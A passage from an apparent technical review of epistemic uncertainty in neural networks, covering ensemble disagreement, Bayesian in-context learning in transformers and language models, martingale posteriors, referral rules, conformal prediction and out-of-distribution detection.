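Since the true posterior is unknown, these experiments can reveal a wrong trend, but a correct trend doesn't establish that the uncertainty is the right size. For the straight line fitted earlier to five measurements between x = 8 and x = 12, the exact epistemic variance at x = 0 is 10.2σ², and the mean-field approximation gives 0.2σ². If we take every measurement ten times, the two variances fall to 1.02σ² and 0.02σ². Both follow a power law with γ = 1, so a plot of the approximate variance against the amount of data would show the correct trend even though every value on it was 51 times too small.

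Disagreement also leaves out any error that all the networks share. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues separate the two by splitting the average loss of an ensemble's members, after subtracting the loss that no model could avoid:

average member loss − unavoidable loss = (average member loss − ensemble loss) + (ensemble loss − unavoidable loss)

The first bracket is the improvement from combining the members, and it is zero if they all agree. The second is the error that remains afterwards, which cannot be estimated from their disagreement. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call the first part visible and the second invisible, and argue that Rosso and colleagues measured power laws only for the visible part.

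The researchers tested how the amount of training data affects language models that predict text one character at a time. They trained these models themselves because the learning rate of public models changes during training, which makes intermediate versions hard to compare. Beyond about 25 bytes of training text per weight, more data hardly changed the disagreement.

Model size mattered more. In a family of public models trained on web text, a tenfold increase in size lowered the disagreement by about 31% and the shared error by about 42% (fitted exponents of 0.162 and 0.240). The estimate of the shared error depends on the unavoidable loss, which nobody knows exactly for natural text. Still, the results suggest a benefit of size that the tests on small image networks could not detect. Disagreement made up a greater share of the total avoidable error in larger language models, because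 the shared error fell faster.

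## Transformers that learn from examples in the prompt

In the experiments so far, networks learned by changing their weights. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, can also learn with its weights fixed. If its prompt lists a few inputs with their outputs and then gives a new input, it often produces the right output, even when the task never appeared in its training data. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. Here the data D is the examples in the prompt, and the unknown θ describes the task they come from, such as a coin's chance of heads. A Bayesian forecast would be wide after a few examples and would narrow as the prompt gained more. The way transformers learn gives some reason to expect their forecasts to do the same.

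### Why training favours the Bayesian forecast

Suppose we train a transformer on millions of coin sequences. For each sequence, we draw a new θ uniformly between 0 and 1, toss the coin, and use log loss to train the network to predict each toss from the earlier ones. We never give the network θ.

The training sequences that begin with two heads come from many different coins, but the network receives the same two flips as input each time, so it has to give the same probability, q, that the next flip is heads. By Laplace's rule, three quarters of these sequences continue with heads. The average loss is −¾ log q − ¼ log(1−q), which is lowest at q = ¾. The plug-in prediction, q = 1, has an infinite average loss.

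Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, give the general argument, which matches Aitchison's result for the predictive distribution. After a prompt c, the forecast with the lowest average loss is p(y|c), the frequency with which y follows c in training. Adding up over the tasks that could have produced c gives

p(y|c) = ∫ p(y|θ) p(θ|c) dθ.

This is the predictive distribution, which averages over tasks with the mix of training tasks as the prior. Agarwal and colleagues stress that they make no claim about a posterior over the network's weights.

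The argument only identifies the best possible forecast, which a network of limited size and training may not reach. Prompts that hardly ever occur in training also contribute almost nothing to the loss, so training does little to make the network's forecasts for them Bayesian.

Small transformers can come very close to the exact Bayesian forecast on prompts like those in their training. In one of Agarwal and colleagues' tests, each sequence reveals a random one-to-one matching between 20 inputs and 20 outputs, one pair at a time. Each pair rules out one output, so the exact forecast gives equal probability to each remaining output. The forecasts of a transformer with 2.7 million weights diverged from the exact ones by no more than 0.0008 natural-log units. The transformer could not have memorized the matchings, since there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them and training used 100,000.

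*Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) tests whether transformers also learn the prior. One transformer was trained on coins whose chance of landing on 1 was either 0.2 or 0.8, and another on coins with uniformly distributed chances. On new coins of the 0.2 and 0.8 kinds, the first transformer's loss was 2.293 bits lower over 256 tosses. The losses of the two exact Bayesian forecasts differed by 2.290 bits.

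A transformer can also imitate the Bayesian forecast when the forecast's assumptions are wrong. Feder and Urbanke trained another transformer on sequences in which every symbol stood for a pair of values that changed independently of each other. They then scrambled the symbols, so that no parameter setting fitted the sequences. They calculated that the Bayesian forecast would keep losing about 2.24 bits per symbol more than a forecaster who knew the true process, however long the sequence. After 1,024 symbols, the extra loss was 2.30 bits for the Bayesian forecast and 2.31 for the transformer.

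Transformers need to be larger to learn harder structure. When the pairing of symbols with values was hidden and changed with every sequence, two-layer transformers still had an extra loss of about 0.14 bits after 1,024 symbols. Eight-layer transformers with more training reached 0.040 bits, compared with 0.038 for the exact forecast.

### TabPFN and other prior-data fitted networks

A *prior-data fitted network* applies this method to practical prediction. Its designers write a program that acts as the prior by generating artificial data sets, and they train a transformer to predict the missing labels in them. A user puts a real table in the prompt, including the rows that lack labels, and the network outputs a predictive distribution for each missing label. The training takes a lot of computation but happens only once, and users don't have to compute a new posterior for each table.

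The best-known example is TabPFN, from the company Prior Labs. Its first version handled 1,000 rows and 100 columns, while the version released in September 2026 accepts a million rows and 6,000 columns. Prior Labs' technical report for that release, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), ranks it first of 89 methods on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 data sets with 748 to 150,000 rows (*Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models*, 2026). A variant that spends extra computation on each prediction beat the best rival foundation model (another model trained once and applied to new tables through the prompt) on 57% of the test splits, and the best method of any other type on 96%. In November 2026, however, *Mitra-v2* (Kong, 2026) reported that Amazon's competing model leads among single models on TabArena.

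Other benchmarks show more limits. *TabBioMed* (Ioannidis, 2026) compared 23 models on 94 biomedical tables. Foundation models predicted best as a group, but decision-tree methods and carefully tuned ordinary neural networks were competitive, and often won when time or computing power was short. *Beyond IID* (2026) found that open foundation models do well with up to 100,000 training rows but lose to tuned conventional methods on larger tables. They also lose on grouped data, where the rows to predict come from a group missing from the training rows, such as a new hospital.

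Grouped data breaks the assumption that labelled and unlabelled rows come from the same process. Prior Labs responded by adding artificial tables with this kind of mismatch to the prior. It reports that the new version matches the best conventional methods on grouped tables of up to 100,000 rows, but that tuned networks still lead on grouped data overall.

Prior Labs also reports first place among 52 entries on ScoringBench, which scores the whole predictive distribution of a numerical forecast. This is better evidence about the widths than a ranking by accuracy. But a forecast's width reflects both noise and a lack of data, and a good score doesn't show how much of the width comes from each.

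### When a forecasting rule has a posterior behind it

A transformer outputs forecasts without labelling anything as a prior or a posterior. Whether its forecasts could have come from a prior depends on *exchangeability*. A forecasting rule is exchangeable if it gives a sequence the same probability in every order. Under Laplace's rule, for example, heads, heads, tails has a probability of ½ × ⅔ × ¼ = 1/12, and heads, tails, heads has a probability of ½ × ⅓ × ½ = 1/12.

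The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a rule is exchangeable for sequences of every length if and only if some prior over θ reproduces it exactly, with the observations independent once θ is known. A forecaster who treats the examples as exchangeable therefore makes Bayesian predictions, even if no prior appears in the calculation.

The "every length" condition matters. Suppose we draw both balls from an urn with one black and one white ball. Black–white and white–black are equally likely, so the two draws are exchangeable, but no hidden chance of black makes them independent. If that chance were strictly between 0 and 1, independent draws would sometimes both be black. If it were exactly 0 or 1, they would always be the same colour.

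Testing every ordering is impractical, so researchers test a consequence of exchangeability, the martingale property. Falck and colleagues write it as

p(yₙ₊₁ = y | D) = p(yₙ₊ₖ = y | D)

for every k, where D contains n observations. With the tosses in between unknown, the forecast for the hundredth toss from now has to equal the forecast for the next one.

The martingale property is weaker than exchangeability. Suppose a rule starts with a 0.5 chance of heads and moves its forecast a fifth of the way towards 1 after heads and towards 0 after tails. The average of its possible next forecasts, weighted by its own predictions, equals its current forecast, so the martingale property holds. But the sequence heads, tails, heads has a probability of 0.096, while tails, heads, heads has a probability of 0.104, because recent tosses affect the forecast more.

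A violation also doesn't prove that a model isn't Bayesian. It means that the model's forecast for the hundredth toss of a coin, for example, differs from its forecast for the next one. Its forecasts for the hundredth toss are still consistent with each other, as they are for any model that generates one item at a time, because the forecast for that toss is by definition an average over the possible results of the tosses before it. Someone predicting tosses of a coin that wears down could violate the condition in this way and still follow Bayes' rule. A violation is a fault only if the order of the data carries no information, as in Falck and colleagues' drug trial.

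### Recovering uncertainty from continuations

Unlike the forecast for the next toss, longer continuations can show how much a model has learned about the coin. We have the model generate a toss, add it to the prompt, and repeat until there are N new tosses, then record the fraction of them that are heads. We restart from the original prompt and do this many times. If the model's prediction rule is exchangeable, each fraction approaches a value of θ drawn from the posterior as N grows, and the spread of the fractions measures epistemic uncertainty.

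The next table compares two forecasters that both give heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss. One applies Laplace's rule after 7 heads in 10 tosses, and the other is told that the chance of heads is exactly 2/3. The Laplace figures follow from the beta-binomial variance.

| Tosses per continuation | Standard deviation of the fraction, Laplace's rule | Standard deviation of the fraction, known chance |
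|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.471 | 0.471 |
| 10 | 0.194 | 0.149 |
| 100 | 0.138 | 0.047 |
| 1,000 | 0.132 | 0.015 |
| Unlimited | 0.131 | 0 |

Under Laplace's rule, a few early heads in a continuation raise the forecast for all its later tosses, so the share of heads varies more between continuations. If the chance of heads, θ, is known, early heads don't change the forecast, and the share of heads approaches θ as the continuation gets longer. In principle, the joint forecast for two tosses is enough to measure the uncertainty about θ, because the covariance of the tosses equals the posterior variance of θ, here 0.017.

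Falck and colleagues call the resulting distribution the *martingale posterior*, because the martingale property is enough to make the forecasts settle on a limit. The limits may still not be sensible. Under the rule that moves a fifth of the way each time, every continuation ends up nearly all heads or nearly all tails, so the spread is as large as it can be, however much data the prompt contained. One therefore also has to check that the spread shrinks with more data.

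Researchers can use the same method to estimate uncertainty about quantities that a model never outputs. TabPFN predicts labels, not the parameters a statistician might want, such as a regression slope. *TabMGP* (2025) builds a martingale posterior for such parameters from TabPFN's predictions alone, and reports reliable results on artificial and real data. The theory behind it is incomplete. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) reports that tests of whether TabPFN meets a sufficient condition for the method have been inconclusive because they need so much simulation.

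### Transformers with a known prior

Aswadi and colleagues applied the method to transformers they had trained themselves, so they knew the correct prior and posterior. They trained one on tosses of coins whose chances of giving a one were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. When they gave it 32 tosses with 5 ones, the estimates from its continuations closely followed the exact posterior, which has a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.064. With an empty prompt, the estimates followed the uniform prior.

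Other networks learned from a fixed list of tasks. When the list held eight regression problems, the recovered prior matched those eight, and prompts from one of them gave the matching posterior. With longer lists, the posterior moved away from the list and towards the continuous distribution that the problems were drawn from, although matching the list would have given a lower training loss. With 32 problems, the network first approached the continuous distribution, then moved back towards the list as training continued. The posterior therefore depended on how long the network had trained, as epistemic uncertainty did in the experiments on image networks.

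On regression prompts unlike those in training, the recovered posterior matched neither version. Aswadi and colleagues don't know whether the network follows some other rule there or its continuations are too far from exchangeable for the method to work. An unfamiliar prompt doesn't always prevent a match, though. Feder and Urbanke's transformer stayed close to the Bayesian forecast on scrambled sequences, which were also unlike its training data.

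### Uncertainty about the task and about the weights

Disagreement between networks and the spread of continuations measure different things. In *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, Qchohi and Rossi (2026) trained a transformer to infer a and b from worked examples in the prompt. The examples were arithmetic problems of the form z = ax + by, where only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number counts. Qchohi and Rossi approximated the posterior over the network's weights in two ways and varied the number of examples from 1 to 32.

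Accuracy rose steadily with more examples. Epistemic uncertainty, measured as mutual information between the answer and the weights, rose over the first few examples and then fell sharply. The average entropy of the individual forecasts, which is supposed to measure aleatoric uncertainty, fell throughout.

The problems contain no noise, so the aleatoric term must be measuring uncertainty about the task. With only one example, many values of a and b remain possible, and a good network spreads its forecast over the answers they imply. If every plausible weight setting gives the same spread, the mutual information is zero, even though nobody could know the answer yet. The initial rise could occur because forecasts narrow before they converge across weight settings, which may also explain part of the rise seen with very small image training sets.

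### Language models on coins and numbers

General language models are harder to analyze because their training text isn't made up of coin sequences with a known prior. Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 and Mistral, each with 7 billion weights, and OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some tests, GPT-4. The prompts contained coin tosses, readings from a normal distribution, or sentences about patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

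The researchers generated many continuations of each prompt. They checked whether the average and the link between successive items stayed the same along a continuation. They took the acceptable range from an exact Bayesian model that generated continuations in the same way. With 50 coin tosses in the prompt, even a prior that strongly favoured tails gave nearly the same range.

When the models generated 25 more tosses, most stayed within the range. The main exception was GPT-4 on coins with chances of 0.3 and 0.5. With 100 generated tosses, the models left the range more often. On normally distributed data with a mean of −1, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 deviated in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on the sentences about patients. On coins, the largest GPT-3 model did better than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, perhaps because OpenAI had trained those two to follow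 instructions.

Small errors accumulate in a long continuation. If a model departs from the Bayesian rule at 1% of its steps, it does so at least once in 22% of 25-toss continuations and 63% of 100-toss continuations. Falck and colleagues therefore kept most continuations short.

The test of how the spread of estimates shrinks with more data covered only a fair coin and short continuations, the one setting in which all the models roughly passed the other tests. The spread shrank at close to the Bayesian rate for Mistral and the largest GPT-3, and too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's spread was also too narrow when the prompt contained few tosses, so the model was overconfident where data was scarcest.

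### The cost of not being exactly Bayesian

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exactly Bayesian and ask how much this adds to their log loss. In the revised version, they compare next-toss forecasts from two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with an exact Bayesian forecast. After 256 tosses in a single arbitrary order, the divergence from the Bayesian forecast was 0.020 bits for the model with 7 billion weights and 0.011 bits for the one with 14 billion. With four possible symbols instead of two, the divergences were 0.039 and 0.022 bits.

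These numbers are small, but so is the uncertainty left after 256 tosses. Not knowing the coin's chance of heads adds only about 1/(2 × 256) natural-log units, or 0.003 bits, to the exact Bayesian forecast's loss. The smaller model's loss is another 0.020 bits higher, which makes its forecast about as good as an exact Bayesian forecast after 30 tosses. The larger model's forecast is about as good as an exact one after 50 tosses.

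At 256 tosses the Bayesian and plug-in forecasts also nearly coincide, so a model close to one is close to the other. The comparison is more informative with fewer tosses. For the results in the next table, Chlon and colleagues averaged each model's forecasts over different orderings of the prompt. The "advantage" is how much closer, in bits, this average was to the Bayesian forecast than to the plug-in forecast.

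| Tosses in the prompt | Divergence from Bayes, 7 billion | Advantage over plug-in, 7 billion | Divergence from Bayes, 14 billion | Advantage over plug-in, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.011 | 0.134 | 0.019 | 0.147 |
| 16 | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.007 |
| 64 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| 256 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

About half of the four-toss prompts contained only heads or only tails. The plug-in then gives the other outcome a probability of zero, which Chlon and colleagues raised slightly to keep the divergence finite. The language models gave the missing outcome some probability, as a Bayesian forecast does. But the results don't identify one prior. Against Laplace's rule, which is Bayesian with a slightly different prior, the advantage at four tosses was less than 0.02 bits, and in longer prompts it sometimes vanished or changed sign.

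A regression test compared model forecasts with a Bayesian forecast and a narrower plug-in forecast, which used the least-squares line without the extra variance for uncertain weights. The prompts listed pairs of numbers from a noisy straight line. With four pairs, the smaller model's distribution for the next digit was closer to the Bayesian one than to the plug-in one in 95% of prompts, by 0.65 bits on average. Its variance also tended to be larger where the Bayesian variance was larger, with a correlation of 0.57 at four pairs and 0.74 at 16. But the model's forecasts didn't match the Bayesian ones closely, with a divergence of 0.77 bits at four pairs and 0.13 bits at a hundred.

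### Averaging over orderings

The paper's title refers to the effect of order. Let b be the Bayesian forecast, q the model's forecast for one ordering, and q̄ its average over orderings. Chlon and colleagues show that

average of KL(b ‖ q) = KL(b ‖ q̄) + J

where J is never negative. Suppose b gives heads 0.7, and the model gives 0.6 for one ordering and 0.8 for another. The average forecast is exactly right, but the single forecasts lose 0.036 bits on average. All of that loss is J. For the smaller Qwen model at 256 tosses, averaging reduced the divergence to about a tenth of the single-order value.

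Much of the order effect comes from the signal that gives a transformer the position of each item. When Chlon and colleagues restarted this signal at every example, the variance between orderings fell by a factor of 21, but the forecasts became slightly worse. Small transformers they trained without a position signal gave the same forecast for every ordering.

### Repeated answers and repeated choices

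Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, moved from coins to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) answer the same question repeatedly while its earlier answers stayed in the prompt. The average probability of each option shifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. The early shift violates the martingale property. Starting the prompt with five independently sampled answers greatly reduced it, as did fine-tuning the model to keep its forecasts steady.

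Falck and colleagues saw the opposite pattern, in which their models behaved well at first and drifted later. The two results don't conflict, because those models started from at least 50 observations in most tests, while Llama 3.1 started with a question and no answers. Kim and colleagues also point out that a steady average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it. The repeated answers add no new evidence about the question, so a model that is sure of a wrong answer can settle on it without drifting.

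Transformers trained for a specific task also fail some tests. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, studied transformers trained to choose between options with unknown payoffs, such as slot machines. Training with log loss should lead such a network to choose each option with the posterior probability that it is best, a strategy called Thompson sampling. But the networks' choices changed when the researchers reordered the past results, and versions that could also generate payoffs violated the martingale property. Both problems occurred even when the networks earned about as much as Thompson sampling, and building order-invariance into the networks did not remove the violations.

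### Why the verdicts differ

| Study | Models | Trained for the task? | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Small transformers | Yes | Next item | Very close to Bayes |
| Feder and Urbanke | Small transformers | Yes | Next item | Close, if large enough |
| Aswadi and colleagues | Small transformers | Yes | Spread of continuations | Match on familiar prompts |
| Chen and colleagues | Decision transformers | Yes | Reordering and continuations | Violations |
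| Chlon and colleagues | Qwen2.5 | No | Next item, single and averaged orders | Close on coins, less so on regression |
| Falck and colleagues | Llama 2, Mistral, GPT models | No | Continuations | Violations, more when long |
| Kim and colleagues | Llama 3.1 | No | Repeated answers | Early drift, then steady |

Training explains part of the pattern. Training only on coin tosses favors predictions that ignore their order. For a general language model, a string of zeros and ones might be coin tosses, a code or someone's attempt to look random, and in most text the order matters. Its forecasts could be a sensible average over all these possibilities and still violate exchangeability. Falck and colleagues' negative result therefore rules out a Bayesian treatment of the tosses as exchangeable, but the model could still be making Bayesian predictions over a wider class of texts.

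The same model can also count as close to Bayesian in a paper that tests next-item forecasts and as not Bayesian in one that tests long continuations. For example, a model's forecast for a nearly fair coin might always be one percentage point above Laplace's rule. This adds about 0.0003 bits per toss to its log loss, far below the 0.011 bits that Chlon and colleagues count as close. But in a long continuation the model adds its own slightly biased tosses to the prompt, so after 50 real tosses and 100 generated ones, its average forecast has risen by another percentage point. A martingale test would detect this drift with enough continuations.

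In Chen and colleagues' tests, a large enough sample can also make any systematic difference statistically significant, however small it is. Log loss measures the size of a departure, but for coins it can miss an error in the spread. A model could correctly forecast 0.5 for a fair coin after four tosses and still generate continuations that vary too little, the kind of overconfidence Falck and colleagues found in GPT-3.5.

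The martingale test can also miss overconfidence. A plug-in forecaster that updates the observed frequency after every generated toss passes the test for coins, because the frequency stays the same on average. But after ten heads in ten tosses, that forecaster generates heads forever and shows no uncertainty. Chlon and colleagues' comparison at four tosses would detect this problem, while a test that starts from 50 tosses of a roughly fair coin would not.

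Averaging over orderings improves the model's result, but a user who sends one prompt with a single list of examples doesn't get that benefit. For that user, the relevant figure for Qwen2.5 at 256 tosses is 0.020 bits, not the averaged 0.002. None of these studies ran both the next-item comparison and the continuation test on the same general language model, and all the general models they tested date from 2024 or earlier.

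## Deciding when to trust a prediction

Someone who receives a forecast has to choose between acting on it and handing the case to a person. The choice depends on how harmful each possible mistake would be and how likely it is.

### The referral rule

Suppose a wrong automatic decision has a loss of 10, and referral to a person who always gets it right has a loss of 1. If the chance of error is e, deciding automatically has an average loss of 10e. Referral has the lower average loss when e exceeds 0.1, so the rule is to refer in those cases.

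In the example of MacKay's correction, the classifier predicts the same class with a confidence of 0.95 when using only its best-fitting weights and 0.87 when uncertainty about the weights is included. The expected loss from acting is 0.5 at a confidence of 0.95, so the system acts, but it rises to 1.3 at 0.87, so the system refers the case.

The threshold for acting on a prediction is lower if the person who would otherwise decide also makes mistakes. If a referral has a loss of 1, a mistake has a loss of 10, and the person is wrong 4% of the time, then referring has an expected loss of 1 + 0.04 × 10 = 1.4. Acting on a prediction that is 87% likely to be right has an expected loss of 0.13 × 10 = 1.3, so acting is better.

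The confidence needed to act on a prediction also changes if some errors are worse than others. Suppose the harm of a missed disease is scored as 50, an unnecessary treatment as 5 and a referral as 1. An automatic all-clear then has less expected harm than a referral only if the chance of disease is below 2%, and automatic treatment only if it is above 80%. The system therefore refers a patient with a 97% chance of being healthy, but treats one with an 85% chance of being ill.

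Some organizations can't set a threshold from costs because they have a fixed number of reviewers. A clinic that can check only a fifth of its scans needs to know which fifth is the most doubtful. Gillis and Trappenberg describe this trade-off, known as selective prediction, as a curve that plots the error rate on the cases a model keeps against the share of cases it keeps. Choosing which cases to review depends only on their ranking, which averaging over the weights can change. For example, a second input with a score of 2.5 and no uncertainty about that score has a confidence of 0.92 with or without averaging. It ranks as more doubtful than the first input when we use the first input's plug-in confidence of 0.95, but less doubtful when we use its averaged confidence of 0.87.

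When a threshold is based on costs, the confidences themselves have to be right, and forecasts that are too wide waste money. In Kristiadi and colleagues' experiment with two classes of handwritten digits, the last-layer Laplace approximation lowered the average confidence on ordinary test images from 99.9% to 79.4% without changing the accuracy. With an average that low, at least a quarter of the digits must have confidences below 90%, and a 90% threshold would send them all to a person.

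### More data or a better measurement

The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty matters when it is possible to reduce the uncertainty before deciding. For a single choice between acting on a prediction and referring the case, the distinction makes no difference, because the expected loss depends only on the total chance of error.

Suppose two models each face a thousand similar cases with 87% confidence. In the first model, every plausible parameter setting gives 87%. In the second, half the posterior weight is on a setting that gives 99% and half is on one that gives 75%. Without further information, both models should refer all their cases, at a total cost of 1,000.

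More training data can't help the first model, but it could reveal which of the second model's settings is right. If the 99% setting is right, the second model can act on every case, at an expected cost of 100. If the 75% setting is right, it still refers every case, at a cost of 1,000. The average is 550, compared with 1,000 without the data, so the data is worth up to 450.

The first model needs a better measurement of each case. Suppose a sharper scan would raise its confidence to 99% in three quarters of cases and lower it to 51% in the rest. The model could then act on the clear cases and refer the others, which would reduce the average cost per case from 1 to 0.325. The scan is worth buying if it costs less than 0.675 per case. If no such scan exists, the model can only be cautious, either by referring the case or by choosing the action that would do the least harm if it failed.

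Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Orchestration Should Be Bayes-Consistent*, apply the same reasoning to systems that combine several language models and software tools. They propose leaving the language models unchanged and adding a controller that tracks the probability of each fact the task depends on, such as whether a piece of code will pass its tests. The controller calls another tool only if the expected improvement justifies the call. It can also hand the decision to a person.

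Repeated tool calls can give correlated evidence. Suppose a controller starts with even odds that some code works, and a reviewing model approves 90% of working code and 30% of faulty code. One approval raises the probability that the code works to 75%. Three independent approvals would raise it to 96%, enough to release the code under a rule that the probability of a fault must be below 0.1. But if the three approvals come from one model repeating itself, the probability is still 75%, and releasing the code has an expected loss of 2.5 if releasing faulty code counts as a loss of 10. Possible remedies include giving such evidence less weight and recalibrating against measured outcomes.

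Papamarkou and colleagues present design sketches in a position paper, but they don't report a trial. They concede that there is limited evidence that systems run by ordinary prompting perform worse for lack of explicit probabilities, especially in short tasks where mistakes are easy to correct.

### Choosing which example to label

When labels are expensive, a model's uncertainty can guide which examples to label. In drug discovery, one label may be a laboratory measurement of one compound. Gillis and Trappenberg describe the standard Bayesian method, which picks the example whose label has the highest mutual information with the model's parameters.

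Suppose two networks are equally plausible, and there are three unlabelled pictures of cats or dogs. Entropies are in bits.

| Picture | First network, cat | Second network, cat | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Disputed | 95% | 5% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Clear | 99% | 95% | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

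The averaged forecast is equally uncertain about the blurred picture and the disputed one. A label for the blurred picture would not help determine which network is right, because both networks gave that label the same probability. If the disputed picture turns out to be a cat, the odds in favour of the first network rise from even to 19 to 1.

The scores are less useful for choosing many examples at once. Ten near-copies of the disputed picture each score 0.71 bits, and these scores add up to 7.1 bits. But finding out which of two equally plausible networks is right gives only one bit, and the first label supplies most of it. A method that picks the ten highest scores can therefore waste most of its labels, unless it also accounts for how much the examples' information overlaps.

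Information about the parameters can also be irrelevant to the decision. For the straight line through five points between −2 and 2, a new measurement at x = 10 would provide 1.74 bits about the line's weights, and one at x = 0 only 0.13 bits. But the measurement at x = 0 is more useful to someone who only needs a forecast there, because it lowers the predictive variance at x = 0 from 1.200σ² to 1.167σ². The one at x = 10 lowers it only to 1.196σ², because it mostly reduces uncertainty about the slope. The better criterion is how much information a new label provides about the outcome of interest, which is the quantity in Fellaji and colleagues' theorem on how uncertainty falls.

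### Monitoring a cracked plate

An engineer inspecting an aircraft wing faces a similar choice between collecting more data and improving the sensors. Cho and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct the strain across carbon-fibre plates. To separate the two needs, their system maps aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately, so an engineer can see whether a prediction is uncertain in some area because the data is noisy or because the model falls short.

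The bending tests, which imitate the load on a wing, used eight plates, one intact and seven with cracks between 1 and 15 mm long. A camera system measured the true strain at 168 points. Each plate went through five tests, four for training and one for evaluation. The reconstructions explained more than 90% of the variation in strain.

That figure measures how accurate the reconstruction is, not whether the uncertainty maps are right. The test runs also used the same kinds of plate as the training runs, so they don't show what the maps would look like for an unfamiliar crack.

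The maps also leave out one source of error. To simplify the task, Cho and colleagues compressed the 168 strain values into eight numbers that account for about 95% of their variation. The network predicts only those eight numbers, so uncertainty about its weights can't reflect the other 5%. If a new crack changed the strain mainly in that discarded part, both maps could look normal.

### Conformal prediction

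*Conformal prediction* produces error bars with a coverage guarantee and needs no prior or posterior. It can be added to any trained model, which makes it the natural non-Bayesian comparison.

In the simplest form of conformal prediction, the user sets aside n examples not used in training and computes the size of the model's error on each. For a 90% interval, the user sorts these errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at position 0.9 × (n+1), rounded up. With 99 examples, this is the 90th smallest error. The interval for a new case is the model's prediction plus or minus that error.

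The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new case comes from the same process as the 99 others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds however wrong the model is, provided the cases are exchangeable.

These intervals also widen when data is scarce. A 95% interval needs at least 19 examples to be finite. With 18, the method calls for the 19th of 18 ranked values, which doesn't exist, so only an infinitely wide interval has the guarantee.

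The straight line fitted to y = x² shows how the two approaches differ. With plenty of data between −1 and 1, the Bayesian 95% interval is the prediction ±0.62, and the conformal one is about ±0.58. The conformal interval has the correct coverage on average across that range, even though the model is wrong. But it contains about 99% of new observations near x = 0 and only about a fifth of those at x = 1. At x = 3, where the true value is 9, the conformal interval runs from about −0.25 to 0.9. The coverage guarantee doesn't apply there because no example came from that region.

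For classification, the method returns a set of labels instead of an interval. A simple referral rule would act when the set has one label and refer when it has more. This rule can fail even if the coverage guarantee holds. Suppose half of the cases get two labels, one of which is always right, and the other half get a single label that is right 80% of the time. Overall coverage is the promised 90%, but the system is wrong in 20% of the cases it acts on, twice the limit in the referral rule.

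A Bayesian forecast gives a chance of error for each case, which is what a rule for trusting individual predictions needs, but that number is only as trustworthy as the prior and the likelihood. Conformal prediction guarantees an average error rate without relying on either. However, it doesn't separate noise from missing knowledge, so it can't show whether more training data would help. We can combine the two methods by dividing each error by the model's predictive width before sorting, then multiplying the resulting cutoff by the predictive width for the new case. The intervals keep their average guarantee and are wider where the model is less certain.

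Gillis and Trappenberg describe methods for text that return a set of generated answers, with at least one acceptable answer in a chosen proportion of cases. They regard this as the clearest step towards principled uncertainty for language models, but say it still works only in narrow settings.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Every method so far assumes that one of the available labels is correct. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs has no correct label for an airplane, but it may still be confident. Researchers often use uncertainty to detect such inputs, expecting it to be highest far from the training data. Gillis and Trappenberg accept this reasoning but caution that the total entropy of a prediction can be a poor detector.

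Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, reject using a classifier's uncertainty to detect inputs from a different source than its training data. They argue that this uncertainty concerns which label to choose, not where the input came from. A classifier trained to separate cats from dogs can be confident about an airplane that has the features it uses to tell them apart, and uncertain about a familiar photograph that contains both animals.

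Li and colleagues found that networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, can be uncertain about familiar images and confident about unfamiliar ones. Pictures that contained several known objects made the networks uncertain, and the score for telling these pictures from unfamiliar ones was only about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. They also tested 14 networks with the detection threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, the common measures based on label confidence then accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images as well. With the threshold set the same way, a language model that classified pairs of sentences with 96% accuracy accepted more than 92% of the examples from each of two other data sets.

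Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty alone is not enough to detect unfamiliar inputs. With unlimited training data, the posterior concentrates on one parameter setting and epistemic uncertainty disappears, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. They trained a Bayesian last layer on features from a fixed network to separate airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the layer got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and its performance approached that of a single best-fitting layer.

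The distinction between labels and novelty seems right, but the argument about unlimited data depends on the model. A last layer on fixed features has a limited number of weights, so enough data from familiar inputs determines its output everywhere, as it does for a straight line. A Gaussian process with a local kernel stays uncertain far from its data, however much data it has. Whether more data removes the uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs therefore depends on the prior. Scarce data doesn't guarantee that a model will detect unfamiliar inputs either, since the ensembles trained on little data were less uncertain about house numbers than about familiar pictures.

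A user may also care more about wrong labels than about novelty. An unfamiliar scan from a new hospital doesn't need to be referred if every plausible parameter setting gives the same correct diagnosis. But there is reason to refer a scan from the usual hospital if those settings give different diagnoses, and epistemic uncertainty remains useful for detecting such differences. Li and colleagues themselves note that for noisy images or images from other hospitals, users may want a model that handles the change instead of one that flags it.

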